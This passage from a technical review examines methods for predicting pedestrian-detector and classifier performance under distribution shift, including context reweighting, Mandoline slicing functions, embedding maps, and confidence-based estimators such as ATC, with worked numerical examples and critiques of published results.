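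The score also fails to identify features that matter only in combination. Suppose a detector misses 40% of pedestrians whose clothes match the background (dark on dark or light on light) and 10% of those who stand out, and all four combinations are equally common. Its miss rate is then 25% for either clothing shade and 25% for either background. Clothing and background therefore each have zero mutual information with failure, although together they separate a 40% failure rate from a 10% one.

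Battiti uses exclusive-or to show that mutual information can detect a relationship that correlation misses. This works only when the two inputs are measured together, but his selection procedure, like the one in the pedestrian study, measures features one at a time. In the pedestrian study, the brightness of the image and the brightness of the pedestrian's box could plausibly interact in this way.

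Joint mutual information, the score Brown and colleagues favour in their experiments, would partly help. It measures how much information a candidate feature and each selected feature provide together. It would identify the second feature of an exclusive-or pair once the first had been selected, but it gives no basis for selecting the first. With nine features there are only 36 pairs, so an engineer could check them all.

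### A mistaken justification

O'Brien and colleagues present their score as an approximation to a quantity called interaction information. For two features it is I(L; C2) − I(L; C2 | C1), and it requires the conditional mutual information:

I(L; C2 | C1) = Σ p(ℓ, c1, c2) log [ p(ℓ | c1, c2) / p(ℓ | c1) ]

Their appendix gives an equivalent formula that includes *p(c1)* as a factor in the fraction's numerator. The main text omits this factor, which would make the result too large by the entropy of the first feature. If that feature were brightness, with ten equally common levels, the error would be 3.3 bits. The omission does not affect the results, because the algorithm uses only mutual information between pairs of variables.

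The choice of target is a more serious problem. Interaction information measures the information about failure that two features share, but a selection method should measure what the second feature adds. In the day and night example, an exact copy of the lighting feature has an interaction information of 0.065 bits, the same as a feature that identified every failure perfectly would have.

The score diverges from interaction information as an independent new feature comes closer to revealing every failure, although the appendix argues that the two converge. For a perfect feature that is independent of the selected one, the score equals the full uncertainty about the outcome, and the interaction information is zero. The appendix's error does not harm the method, because the score correctly ranks the perfect feature far above the copy. Brown and colleagues' derivation gives the score a sounder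 basis and also shows when it fails.

### Choosing the number of features

Each extra feature describes the situation more fully but leaves fewer tests in each context. To choose *K*, the number of features to keep, O'Brien and colleagues split the test set at random into two halves. They measured the failure rate in each context in one half, weighted those rates by how common each context was in the other half to predict that half's failure rate, and compared the prediction with the observed rate. They did this 50 times for each *K* from 1 to 6 and kept the value with the smallest average error. They expected the error to fall while new features were informative and then to rise as contexts became empty. The average error was smallest at *K* = 3, where it was 0.63 points.

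This procedure can detect empty contexts, but it cannot test whether the features correct for a change of domain, because two random halves of one test set have nearly the same mix of light, weather and scenes. A prediction that ignored context would do almost as well. If the detector misses 40% of pedestrians, the failure rates in two random halves of 11,653 pedestrians will differ by about 0.7 points on average. An average over 50 splits is uncertain by almost 0.1 points, so the gap between 0.7 and 0.63 could be chance. The procedure therefore chooses *K* mainly by how much sampling noise affects the prediction at each value.

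An engineer could instead build a shift into the splits, for example by making one half mostly daytime and the other mostly night-time. Leaving out a feature that matters would then raise the error noticeably, by several points. Such splits still cover only the kinds of change that the test set contains.

The ranking is also limited because it uses no information about the operating domain, so it may select a feature whose frequency does not change there. But because the ranking does not depend on the domain, an engineer can select the context subspace once and use it for any number of new domains.

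### Predictions within the Berkeley dataset

O'Brien and colleagues tried the method on Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector, without retraining it. The images came from Berkeley Deep Drive, a set of driving images recorded across the continental United States. They used 10,000 images as the test set and the other 70,000 to build new operating domains. A pedestrian counted as found if the detector reported a person with a confidence above 0.5 and the overlap between its box and the labelled box exceeded half of the total area the two boxes covered. They left out pedestrians whose boxes covered fewer than 300 pixels.

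The algorithm ranked image brightness first, followed by whether the pedestrian was in the road, the scene type, the number of pedestrians in the road, the time of day and the brightness of the pedestrian's box. Weather was not in the top six. Keeping the first three features gave 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 contexts, 30 for pedestrians in the road and 30 for those outside it. The 11,169 pedestrians outside the road gave an average of 372 tests per context, but the 484 in the road gave an average of only 16.

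The four operating domains combined day or night with small groups (fewer than five pedestrians) or large ones. O'Brien and colleagues made separate predictions for pedestrians in the road and outside it, eight in all. Neither time of day nor group size belongs to the context subspace, so the experiment tested whether brightness and scene type could substitute for the features that defined the shift.

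Observed recall ranged from 47% to 87%, so a single prediction for every case, such as the average recall on the test set, would be off by at least 20 points in at least one of them. The context predictions were off by 0.5 to 2.5 points for pedestrians outside the road and by 2 to 5 points for those in it. O'Brien and colleagues single out the prediction for large groups in the road at night as having a significant error, but only one of the 70,000 images fell into that category. If it showed five people in the road, each would account for 20 points of the observed recall, so this case is no evidence for or against the method.

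All the predictions for pedestrians in the road were too low, which is safer than being too high. O'Brien and colleagues attribute this to untested contexts, where they assumed that the detector would miss everyone. If 5% of the pedestrians fall in untested contexts and the detector actually finds 80% of them, this assumption lowers the predicted recall by 4 points. The assumption suits a safety assessment, but it makes the experiment harder to interpret because it could hide errors that would otherwise make the predictions too high.

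Two features of the design made prediction easier than it would be in real deployment. First, the test set and the operating domains came from one dataset, with the same recording and labelling practices, so failure rates within a context were unlikely to change much. Second, O'Brien and colleagues found the mix of contexts in each operating domain by counting its labelled pedestrians. This count did not use the detector's results, but it relied on knowing how many people were present, how bright each image was and who was in the road. An engineer without labels would have to estimate the mix, and counting detections would leave out the people the detector misses.

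### Predictions for JAAD and Cityscapes

A harder test used two datasets recorded by other teams with other cameras. JAAD contains mostly daytime video from residential and city streets in North America and Europe. O'Brien and colleagues took one frame every three seconds, 1,031 in all, and marked by hand which pedestrians were in the road. JAAD does not record scene types, so they labelled the scene type in 100 images and assumed that the proportions held for the rest. They multiplied the frequencies of scene types and brightness levels, which assumes that the two are independent. Cityscapes has 3,475 images from 50 cities, all showing city streets by day in fair weather.

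The failure rates still came from the Berkeley test set. The predictions were off by about 10 points, and the smallest error, for pedestrians in the road in JAAD, was 5 points. Recall was higher than predicted in JAAD and lower than predicted in Cityscapes. O'Brien and colleagues had expected a consistent offset because the test set does not capture changes in the camera and its mounting. They call the results promising.

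The offset has opposite signs in the two datasets, so an engineer can't measure it once and subtract it from the predictions for every new dataset. Adding 10 points would roughly correct the JAAD predictions but leave the Cityscapes predictions about 20 points too high. The Cityscapes error is also more dangerous because it overestimates recall. A detector that needed 75% recall would be accepted on a prediction of 80%, then find only 70% of pedestrians once deployed. An error of 10 points is two to five times as large as the errors for pedestrians in the road within the Berkeley data, and two outside datasets are too few to show whether it is typical.

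### Features that the Berkeley data left out

A selection method can choose only among the features it receives. Ponn, Kröger and Diermeyer (2020), in *Identification and Explanation of Challenging Conditions for Camera-Based Object Detection*, used a longer list of 22 factors, among them distance, occlusion, rotation and bounding-box size. They recorded these for 126,000 objects, including cars and cyclists as well as pedestrians. The objects came from nuScenes, a driving dataset from Boston and Singapore, which they chose because it describes each object in detail. They rejected the Berkeley data because it wasn't detailed enough. They then tested three detectors, including Faster R-CNN.

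Box size affected recall most, raising it from 0% for the smallest boxes to almost 90% for larger ones, and the detectors needed at least 200 to 400 pixels to find anything. Recall was about 20 percentage points lower for objects seen from the side than for those seen from the front or back, and the detectors found adults about 10% more often than children. None of the nine Berkeley features describes size, distance, occlusion or rotation. Two streets with the same brightness and scene type can therefore have quite different failure rates if pedestrians on one are mostly farther away.

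Rain contributed least on average in Ponn and colleagues' analysis of one detector, which fits the low rank of weather in the Berkeley study. Bad weather can still reduce detection performance, by 3% to 27% in the earlier studies they review. A ranking also depends on what the dataset contains. Ponn and colleagues suspect, for instance, that glare scored low only because nuScenes has no images with very strong glare.

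They trained a random forest on the recorded factors to predict whether a detector would find a particular object. They first looked for factors that the others could predict, such as a night flag that repeats the time of day, and removed them unless doing so clearly reduced the forest's accuracy, which left fifteen factors. This avoids the mistake in the rain example, because a factor that overlaps with others can stay if it improves the predictions. A forest can also learn combinations of factors, since each tree splits the data on one factor after another.

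The forests correctly predicted whether a detector would find an object 81.4% to 84.8% of the time, depending on the detector. RetinaNet found 69% of the objects, so always predicting "found" would have been right 69% of the time, which makes the forest's 82.6% less impressive. The forest also wrongly predicted "found" for 27.4% of the objects that RetinaNet missed, so it is a poor basis for a warning about an individual pedestrian.

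The same forest predicted the average detection rate very accurately. It predicted that RetinaNet would find 24,704 of 35,964 objects (68.7%), and RetinaNet found 24,853 (69.1%). The forest wrongly predicted that 3,046 objects would be found and that 3,195 would be missed, but these errors almost cancelled. This is no evidence that the predicted average would be accurate in a new domain, because the forest's training and test images came from the same drives.

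### Slices written by the user

In *Mandoline* (Chen et al., 2021), the user chooses the features by judgement, writing short programs called slicing functions that each return yes or no for an input. One might check whether an image is dark, or whether a comment contains the word "woman". The functions can sometimes be wrong, and their outputs can be correlated. The method runs them on the labelled test set and on unlabelled inputs from the new domain, so unlike context reweighting, it cannot work from weather records alone.

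Chen and colleagues sort the properties of an input into four groups:

- relevant properties that change between the domains and that the user has modelled
- relevant properties that change and that the user has overlooked
- properties that change but are irrelevant to the task
- properties that do not change

Only the first two groups need weights, and leaving out the others avoids the extreme weights that irrelevant features can cause. The slicing functions are imperfect measurements of the first group.

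Twenty yes-or-no functions define more than a million contexts, so counting the tests in each one would fail here too. *Mandoline* avoids the counting by assuming a simple form for the weights:

w = exp( Σ δ_i s_i + Σ δ_ij s_i s_j ) × constant

Here *s_i* is +1 or −1, depending on whether the input truly has property *i*. The second sum covers only pairs that the user has declared dependent. Each function can belong to at most one pair, so with 20 functions there are at most 30 numbers to estimate. The method chooses them to make the reweighted test set as close as possible to the new domain in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. It fits the weights on one half of the labelled data and estimates performance on the other.

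With a single error-free function for "night", the formula reproduces the earlier weights of 3.5 for a night-time test and 0.375 for a daytime one. When there are many functions, the formula is too simple to represent a change in how three properties occur together.

The functions can make mistakes, so the user supplies a small table of error rates for each one. If 90% of the images flagged as night really are night, a flagged image gets a weight of 0.9 × 3.5 + 0.1 × 0.375 = 3.19 instead of 3.5. The user also has to supply error rates for the new domain. Checking those would require labelling some images from that domain, but only for the property, such as whether it is night, and not for the correct answer.

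### What the error bound covers

The earlier bound on *Mandoline*'s error has a formula for each of its three parts. The part for overlooked properties is

Σ p_O(u) Σ |p_O(h | u) − p_T(h | u)|

where *u* stands for the properties that the user has modelled and *h* for the overlooked ones. In the earlier example with wet nights, the user modelled night and overlooked rain. Nights make up 70% of the driving in the new city, and the share of wet nights rises from 25% to 50%. The formula gives 0.7 × (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.35, or 35 points, although the actual error was 7 points. The bound is so loose because it ignores how much rain affects the failure rate. The user also cannot calculate this part, since it depends on properties that nobody has modelled.

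If the bound is to hold with probability 1 − ε, the part for random variation is

largest weight × (constant + 1) × √( ln(4/ε) / number of labelled examples )

For a largest weight of 3.5, 1,000 labelled examples and ε = 5%, the bound is 23 points even if the constant is zero. The standard error in that example was 2.4 points, so the bound is far too loose to serve as a safety margin.

### How much depends on the slices

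The earlier experiments with blurred faces and online comments used exact labels for the groups that had changed. Chen and colleagues repeated the comments experiment, replacing the identity labels with crude keyword searches for words such as "male", "man" or "men". The average error was 0.10 points, about the same as the 0.12 with exact labels. Moderately noisy slices thus did not increase the error when they covered everything that had changed.

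Leaving out a relevant change increased the error much more. In a language task, a network had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The new examples came from HANS, a dataset in which the second sentence always reuses words from the first. The second sentence followed from the first in 98.3% of such pairs in the original data, but in only half of the pairs in HANS. A single slice for shared words gave an average estimation error of 16.9 points. Slices for signs of contradiction cut it to 11.8, slices for sentence structure to 6.9, and slices for the network's own uncertainty to 5.9. Adding the output of a classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart cut it to 0.6.

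Chen and colleagues could see that the error fell because they had labels for HANS. A user without those labels would have five estimates and no indication of which to trust. It also helped that they had moved 1% of HANS, with its labels, into the original data. Without those examples, the original data would have had hardly any cases from which to learn how the network handles shared words that mislead.

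Some of the most useful slices described the network's output instead of its surroundings. When Chen and colleagues moved eight networks from one collection of sentence pairs to a more varied one, they sliced only by the predicted answer and by how uncertain the network was. Their accuracy estimates were off by 3.6 points on average and 5.9 at most, compared with 6.2 and 15.6 for the uncorrected test score. Slicing by uncertainty alone also worked for networks trained to judge film reviews. The estimates were off by an average of 0.2 points on Amazon product reviews and 4.7 points on Twitter messages, where accuracy fell by as much as 23 points.

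Nobody has to record a context to use slices of this kind, which is useful because annotated context features are not always available, as O'Brien acknowledged in the 2022 doctoral thesis.

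## Reading performance from the network's embeddings and confidence

A list of context features covers only what someone thought to record, but the network processes the whole image. If a new lens softens outlines, or a new city has more people half hidden behind parked cars, the network's embeddings and confidence scores may change even though every recorded feature stays the same. Several methods therefore predict performance from the network's embeddings or confidence scores on unlabelled images from the operating domain.

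These methods need images from the new domain, so an engineer cannot use them to rank ten candidate cities from weather records. They also require access to the network's internal outputs, which a supplier may not provide. A claim about a region of embedding space is harder for a safety assessor to check against experience than one about night driving, because the region has no everyday name. The impossibility argument from the bollard example still applies.

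### The embedding map

*Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Wolfinger and colleagues, 2023) replaces recorded contexts with regions of the embedding space. The engineer runs the labelled test set through the network and records each image's embedding and whether the network classified the image correctly. A decision tree then divides the space into regions, called leaves, using yes-or-no tests such as whether the 14th number in the embedding exceeds 0.3. The engineer counts how often the network failed in each leaf. The engineer then runs unlabelled operating images through the same network and tree, and uses the share that reaches each leaf as that leaf's frequency.

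The prediction is the context reweighting formula with leaves in place of contexts:

predicted failure rate = Σ p_O(leaf) g(leaf)

Some operating images fall in regions with no test images. O'Brien and colleagues enclose the tested regions in convex hulls (a convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains a given set of points) and assign the outcome "unknown" to every image outside them. Suppose that, of 1,000 operating images, 500 fall in a leaf with a 5% failure rate, 300 in a leaf with a 30% failure rate and 200 outside the tested regions. The map predicts 25 + 90 = 115 failures and 200 unknown outcomes. The predicted failure rate is therefore 11.5% if the network classifies all the unknown images correctly and 31.5% if it misclassifies them all.

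In the 2021 pedestrian study, by contrast, an untested context counted as a complete failure. Reporting the unknown share separately is more useful because it shows how much of the operating domain the tests missed. A large unknown share is a reason to label more images before deployment. The range from 11.5% to 31.5% is not guaranteed, though, because the failure rates inside the leaves may also change.

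The stability assumption now applies to leaves instead of contexts. This makes it more plausible in one respect, because a leaf groups images that the network processes alike, whatever the reason. But an embedding keeps only what the network extracts from an image. If the network cannot distinguish a distant person from a bollard, images of both fall in the same leaf, and the leaf's failure rate rises when bollards become more common. The increase in bollards would show up in a city's register of street furniture but not in the embeddings.

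### The comparison with context reweighting

In a first version of the work, from 2022, O'Brien and colleagues tested the map on three tasks: recognizing pedestrians, melanoma (a skin cancer) and animals. For each task, they trained three types of network (VGG, AlexNet and DenseNet) and applied them to datasets from other sources. These were Cityscapes and JAAD for pedestrians, ISIC for melanoma, and CODaN and CIFAR-10 for animals, giving 15 combinations of network and dataset. CODaN includes night-time images, although the animal networks had been trained only on daytime ones. The CIFAR-10 images were only 32 × 32 pixels before they were enlarged.

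The 2022 version claimed the best prediction in 13 of the 15 cases. Six of the 15, all with animals, had no context method for comparison because the photographs came without recorded context. The result in the other nine depends on how the unknown images are counted. If they count as correct, the map predicts better than context reweighting in seven cases. If they count as failures, context reweighting is better in five cases, the map is better in three, and one is a tie.

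Counting unknown images as correct gave the better prediction in all six pedestrian cases, but counting them as failures was better in all six animal cases. An engineer without labels would not know which to choose. In the nine cases where the map could be compared with context reweighting, the two methods were about equally accurate. The map's average score was 0.954 or 0.945, depending on how the unknown images were counted, and context reweighting's was 0.949.

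These scores make the errors look small. The published figures fit the formula

score = 2 × min(p, q) ÷ (p + q)

where *p* is the predicted success rate and *q* the true one. A perfect prediction scores 1, but a score of 0.8 is very poor. DenseNet failed on about 41% of the melanoma images, and the map, with unknown images counted as correct, scored 0.800. It had predicted a failure rate of only about 12%, which was 29 points too low. Context reweighting scored 0.971 on the same case, an error of about 3 points. With the other two networks on the same photographs, however, context reweighting was off by at least 11 points.

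The context method also requires the proportions of each class and each context feature in the operating domain, whereas the map used only images. Equal accuracy would therefore favour the map for an engineer who has a week of dashcam footage and no annotations.

In the published 2023 version, O'Brien and colleagues compared the map with other recent methods on the same three kinds of task and found that it had the best average performance. This comparison is better evidence than the count of 13 because it covers more methods. But a good average can still include a case as bad as DenseNet's on melanoma.

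The 2022 version also used the map to identify individual mistakes, by rejecting every image in a leaf where the network had failed more than half the time. This worked better than accepting all the network's answers in four of the six cases with a true failure rate of at least 15%. The other two cases involved animals, where most failures fell outside the tested regions. When the network performed well, rejecting images was often worse than accepting every answer.

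### Three estimates from the same confidence scores

A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer. The simplest estimator averages these probabilities over the operating images and takes the result as the predicted accuracy. This works if the network is well calibrated on those images, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time.

Difference of confidences, which Garg and colleagues credit to Guillory and colleagues (2021), corrects the network's average confidence in the new domain by the gap between average confidence and accuracy on the test set. If average confidence exceeded accuracy by 6 points on the test set, the method subtracts 6 points.

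Garg and colleagues' own method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), counts images instead of averaging scores. It chooses a threshold *t* so that

share of test images with confidence below t = error rate on the test set

and then predicts

error rate in operation = share of operating images with confidence below t

A small example shows how much the three can differ. A network classifies ten test images with confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55, and gets eight right. Its confidences on ten operating images are 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.52.

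| Method | Calculation | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean of the ten operating scores | 76.7% |
| Difference of confidences | 80% − (86.3% − 76.7%) | 70.4% |
| Average thresholded confidence | Threshold 0.75 leaves two test images below it; five operating images lie above it | 50% |

The predictions differ by 27 points because the methods make different assumptions. Averaging assumes that average confidence equals accuracy in the new domain. Difference of confidences assumes that average confidence overstates accuracy by the same amount in both domains. ATC sets a threshold so that the number of test images below it equals the number the network got wrong, and assumes that the same threshold will make these numbers match in operation. The two test images below the threshold don't have to be the two that the network got wrong.

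Garg and colleagues also used a version of ATC based on entropy, which depends on how the probability is spread over all the classes, not just on the largest value. In a 1,000-class network, for example, 60% on one class and 40% on a second gives lower entropy than 60% on one class and the rest scattered over the others.

### How overconfidence breaks the estimates

Neural networks are often more confident than accurate, and the gap tends to grow when the images change. In Garg and colleagues' tests on satellite images, using average confidence to estimate accuracy gave an error of 33.5 percentage points. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 12.8 points. This method divides the network's raw class scores by a constant chosen to make confidence match accuracy on labelled data. Some error remained because the constant was chosen on data from the old domain. Average thresholded confidence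 (ATC) had an error of 2.7 points.

ATC is less sensitive because only the order of the scores matters. If a network is overconfident in the same way everywhere, so that a score of 0.75 should be 0.60, the threshold moves with the scores and the predicted accuracy stays the same. The method fails when the network becomes more confident about wrong answers in the new domain than it was in testing.

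Garg and colleagues proved that ATC predicts accuracy correctly in a simple model with two cues. One cue, such as the shape of a body, is reliable. The other, such as a pavement in the background, usually points to the correct label but sometimes to a wrong one. Suppose the strength of the reliable cue varies evenly between 1 and 9, and the background adds 5 when it points to the correct label and subtracts 5 when it doesn't. The network is wrong when the total is negative, and its confidence grows with the total's distance from zero.

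If the background misleads in 20% of the test images, the network gets half of these wrong (those with a body cue below 5), so the test error is 10%. The threshold that leaves 10% of the images below it is at a distance of 2 from zero. The images below it have a misleading background and a body cue between 3 and 7, and half of them are classified correctly. An equal number of images, with a body cue between 1 and 3, are misclassified but lie above the threshold, so the number of images below the threshold still equals the number of errors.

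If the background misleads in 60% of the operating images, the true error rises to 30%, and ATC also predicts 30%. Suppose fog also weakens the body cue, so that it varies only between 1 and 6. The true error is then 60% × 4/5 = 48%, but ATC predicts 60% × 3/5 = 36%, the share of images below the threshold. ATC overestimates accuracy by 12 points because the fog removes correct answers from below the threshold, while the confident mistakes remain above it.

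The benchmark results show a similar contrast. On photographs that other teams had collected for the same 1,000 object classes, ATC was off by 0.8 points on average, compared with 5.8 for difference of confidences. ATC did much worse on datasets where each class contained subtypes that were not in the training data, as would happen if a network trained on adult pedestrians were tested only on children. Across four such datasets, its average errors ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points, compared with 21 to 29 for difference of confidences. ATC was the better method, but it was still too inaccurate to decide whether a detector meets a safety requirement.

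These tests provide little evidence on whether confidence predicts performance better than recorded context. Garg and colleagues included a form of importance weighting, but it sliced the data only by the network's confidence, because they had no information about what had changed between the domains. ATC clearly beat that version, but it was not compared with importance weighting that sliced the data by the features that had actually shifted.

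### Agreement between two networks

Another method, which Garg and colleagues credit to Jiang and colleagues (2021), trains a second network on the same data from a different random starting point and uses the rate at which the two networks disagree as the predicted error rate. The second network substitutes for labels, so someone with only one fixed network needs the training data and another training run.

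The method works only if the networks share the right number of mistakes. Suppose each network is wrong on 20% of images in a yes-or-no task. If both are wrong on the same 10%, each is also wrong alone on another 10%, so they disagree on 20%, which correctly estimates each network's error rate. If they share mistakes on 18% of images, they disagree on only 4%. If their mistakes are independent, they share mistakes on 4% and disagree on 32%.

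Networks with the same design and training data tend to make the same mistakes, especially in unfamiliar conditions. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason why agreement between networks can overestimate performance in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. In Garg and colleagues' tests on product reviews, the agreement-based estimate was off by 17.9 points, while ATC and even average confidence were within 2.4 points after temperature scaling.

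### Recalibrating for the new domain

Temperature scaling on the test set makes confidence accurate for the test set's mix of images. Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.9 are correct 95% of the time by day and 70% of the time at night, and such answers are equally common in both. In a test set that is 80% day, these answers are correct 90% of the time, which matches their confidence. In an operating domain that is 70% night, they are correct 77.5% of the time.

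The method of Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, called probabilistic adaptive performance estimation, corrects for this by combining importance weighting with confidence. A 2024 version by Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), under the same title, sets out the steps:

1. Train a separate classifier to tell test inputs from operating inputs.
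2. Convert its output into weights. With equally large datasets, a test input that the classifier considers 80% likely to come from the operating domain gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4.
3. Use the weighted test data to fit a function that converts the network's scores into probabilities of the correct label.
4. Apply the function to the operating inputs and calculate the expected accuracy, or another measure.

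In the day and night example, the weights would lower the calibrated value for a score of 0.9 from 90% to 77.5%. Białek and colleagues prove that the error of the accuracy estimate cannot exceed the average error of the calibrated probabilities in the operating domain. Measuring that average requires labels, so the bound explains why the method works but can't be used to calculate a safety margin for the estimate.

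The researchers tested the 2024 version on US census records. Each model predicted a yes-or-no fact about a person, such as whether they had a job. The researchers trained each model on data from 2015, fitted the estimators on data from 2016, and predicted the model's performance in 2017 and 2018, in batches of 2,000 people. Removing small datasets and useless models left 959 combinations of dataset and model. They divided each error by the random variation expected in a batch of that size. On this scale, the average error would be about 0.8 even if performance were stable and known perfectly.

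The new method's average error in predicting accuracy was 0.99, compared with 1.05 for ordinary importance weighting, 1.18 for difference of confidences and 1.58 for ATC. Assuming that accuracy would stay the same as on the old test gave an error of 1.68. ATC was clearly the best method on images, but here it was hardly better than assuming no change. For the F1 score, ATC's error was 3.02, worse than the 2.54 from assuming no change, while the new method's was 0.91.

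These results favour methods that model how the inputs have changed, but the conditions were mild. The inputs were short lists of recorded facts, and the populations were only a few years apart. Białek and colleagues restrict the published method to binary classification on tabular data, and it relies on the covariate shift assumption. With street images, a classifier might distinguish the old camera from the new one almost perfectly, and nearly every test image would then get a weight close to zero. The date stamp caused the same problem for importance weighting.

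### References from outside the network

An overconfident network's outputs cannot be corrected using those outputs alone, so some recent methods compare them with something else. Zang and colleagues do this for radar detectors, which must distinguish target echoes from clutter, such as reflections off the ground or sea. Clutter changes with the surroundings, and labels are hard to get because nobody knows for certain where an uncooperative target was.

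Zang and colleagues show that a detector's average confidence tends to overestimate its performance when the proportions of the labels it predicts drift from the true proportions. They instead use optimal transport to compare the detector's output probabilities with the proportions of labels in the training data. Optimal transport measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other.

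Suppose 10% of the training echoes contained a target, but in a new environment the detector reports a target in 30%, with full confidence in every prediction. Average confidence then predicts an accuracy of 100%. Restoring the training proportions would require moving 20% of the probability from "target" to "clutter", so optimal transport estimates an error rate of 20%. On a public dataset of measured radar echoes, Zang and colleagues report that optimal transport, with or without a threshold, consistently beat the other label-free methods they tested.

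The correction relies on targets being as common as in training. If a busy shipping lane has targets in 30% of its echoes, the detector may be making no mistakes, in which case the estimate of 20% is wrong. The same problem would arise if a pedestrian detector were moved from a suburb to a city centre. The engineer would need an independent estimate of how common pedestrians are there, such as a footfall count.

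A second, more broadly trained network can also serve as the reference. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* uses CLIP, a public model trained on a very large set of captioned images, which can classify a picture by matching it to a written description. The method, Fused Reference Alignment Prediction, first rescales CLIP's probabilities to be about as sharp as those of the network under test. It then averages the two sets of probabilities for each image, giving more weight to the more confident model. The image's score measures how well the tested network's answer agrees with this average, and a threshold fitted on labelled data turns the scores into an error rate, as in ATC.

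Suppose the network gives a crop a 90% probability of showing a pedestrian. If CLIP gives 80%, the score is 0.78. If CLIP gives only 20%, the score falls to 0.56, which may be below the threshold. A bollard that the network misclassifies as a person with high confidence can thus be flagged as a likely error if CLIP recognizes it. CLIP doesn't help when the picture is too dim for any model to classify.

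Averaged over 18 groups of shifted image datasets, the method's error was 6.53 points. The best competitor, a thresholded form of optimal transport, had an error of 6.72, and ATC had an error of about 8.5. The new method had the lowest error on six of the 18 groups. Its error ranged from 2.1 points on one set of everyday objects, where the next best method was off by 7.0, to 12.4 on handwritten digits, where plain average confidence was off by only 2.0.

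One control experiment suggests that the outside model accounts for only part of the improvement over ATC. When the researchers replaced CLIP's predictions with random numbers, the average error rose to 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's. The choice of outside model and its scaling also mattered. SigLIP, another public model, gave an average error of 7.32 points with automatic scaling and 5.65 with fixed scaling. An engineer with no labels from the new domain could not have known which to pick.

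The same experiments show that a method's published error is a poor guide to its error on the next project. The entropy version of ATC was off by 3.5 points on handwritten digits in Garg and colleagues' tests and by 13.8 points in these experiments. The two studies used different networks, and the later one also included networks at earlier stages of training.

### From accuracy to recall

A safety engineer usually needs recall, but most of these methods predict accuracy. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem for chest X-rays, where missing a disease matters more than overall accuracy.

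They fit separate ATC thresholds for the images the network classifies as positive and those it classifies as negative. The first threshold predicts what share of the positive classifications are correct, and the second does the same for the negative ones. One can use these two shares to estimate the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, and so any measure based on them.

For example, a network might classify 300 of 1,000 crops as "pedestrian" and 700 as "no pedestrian". If the method predicts that 90% of the positive answers and 95% of the negative ones are correct, the expected counts are 270 detected pedestrians and 35 missed ones. The predicted recall is then 270 ÷ 305 = 88.5%, and the predicted accuracy is (270 + 665) ÷ 1,000 = 93.5%.

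Recall is much harder to predict than accuracy, because it depends heavily on the small number of misses. If 97% of the negative answers are correct instead of 95%, the misses fall from 35 to 21, which raises accuracy by 1.4 points but recall by 4.3.

Flühmann and colleagues trained nine networks, one for each combination of three hospital datasets and three conditions, and applied each to the two datasets it had not seen. The two-threshold method predicted accuracy with an average error of 2.8 points, compared with 6.4 for ordinary ATC. Its error for recall was 10.5 points, the lowest of the five methods they tried, compared with 16.0 for ordinary ATC with recall put in place of accuracy. On new images from the network's own hospital dataset, the two-threshold method's error for recall was 4.0 points.

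They also created shifts on purpose. In one experiment, they added white bars to the images so that the bars usually accompanied the disease, and the network learned to rely on them. Its performance fell as images that broke this pattern became more common. All the estimates fell too, but by less, because the network stayed overconfident on the images where the bars misled it. In the foggy example, ATC likewise captured only part of the decline.

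In another experiment, they varied the share of patients with the disease from 5% to 95%, without changing what either group's X-rays looked like. The network's true recall stayed constant, as expected under label shift. The two-threshold method predicted a change because it calculates recall from the shares of positive and negative answers that are correct, which depend on how common the disease is. The cruder version of ATC did better on recall and worse on precision. Flühmann and colleagues therefore recommend accompanying any estimate of performance with a check of which kind of shift has occurred.

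### Lanes and other objects that a detector can miss

A classifier gives a confidence for every image, but a detector gives one only for the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it misses gets no score. If a detector misses every child and finds every adult with 95% confidence, its average confidence is 95% no matter how many children there are.

*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) studies this difficulty for a network that finds lane markings in road images. The number of lanes varies from image to image, and an image with no reported lanes may show a junction without markings or a road whose markings the network missed. Such an image has no confidence values to average, so *LanePerf* sets the average-confidence estimate to zero.

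Their own method trains a second network to predict the lane detector's F1 score from the detector's embedding of each lane it found and a CLIP embedding of the whole image. When the detector reports no lanes, a learned placeholder replaces the lane embeddings, so the prediction depends on the image embedding. The second network is trained with labels from the original domain, without any data from the new conditions.

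The researchers trained lane detectors on residential streets, clear weather or daytime driving, and tested them in ten other conditions. F1 fell from 0.60 on residential streets to 0.41 on urban ones and 0.37 in parking lots. Rain lowered it from 0.61 to 0.47. Fog and darkness made almost no difference. A designer choosing context features by intuition would probably not have guessed this.

The methods predicted the F1 score of individual video segments of about 200 frames. LanePerf's average error was 0.117. Average confidence came second with 0.130, ahead of difference of confidences (0.176) and ATC (0.183). LanePerf had the lowest error in eight of the ten conditions, but average confidence beat it at night and on highways. When Wu and colleagues removed the lane descriptions, which carry information about how the detector responded to the conditions, and kept only CLIP's description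 of the image, the predictions became worse than those of average confidence.

The simpler methods rank in the reverse of the order that Garg and colleagues found for image classifiers. Wu and colleagues suggest that the corrections in ATC and difference of confidences fit the original domain too closely. This reversal and the census results mean that an engineer cannot choose a confidence method by its ranking on another task.

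The 11.7-point error is for short segments. The error for a whole domain could be smaller because errors in different segments can cancel, so the figure is not directly comparable with context reweighting's 10-point errors on JAAD and Cityscapes. Wu and colleagues also did not test the simplest alternative, which is to assume that the score stays the same in the new domain. Their published F1 scores for whole domains imply that this assumption would have been off by 8.3 points on average, with errors from 0 on highways to 23 in parking lots. An engineer would have reason to prefer LanePerf to the old test score only if its average error on the same whole domains were below 8.3 points.

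## Recreating the new conditions by image editing or simulation

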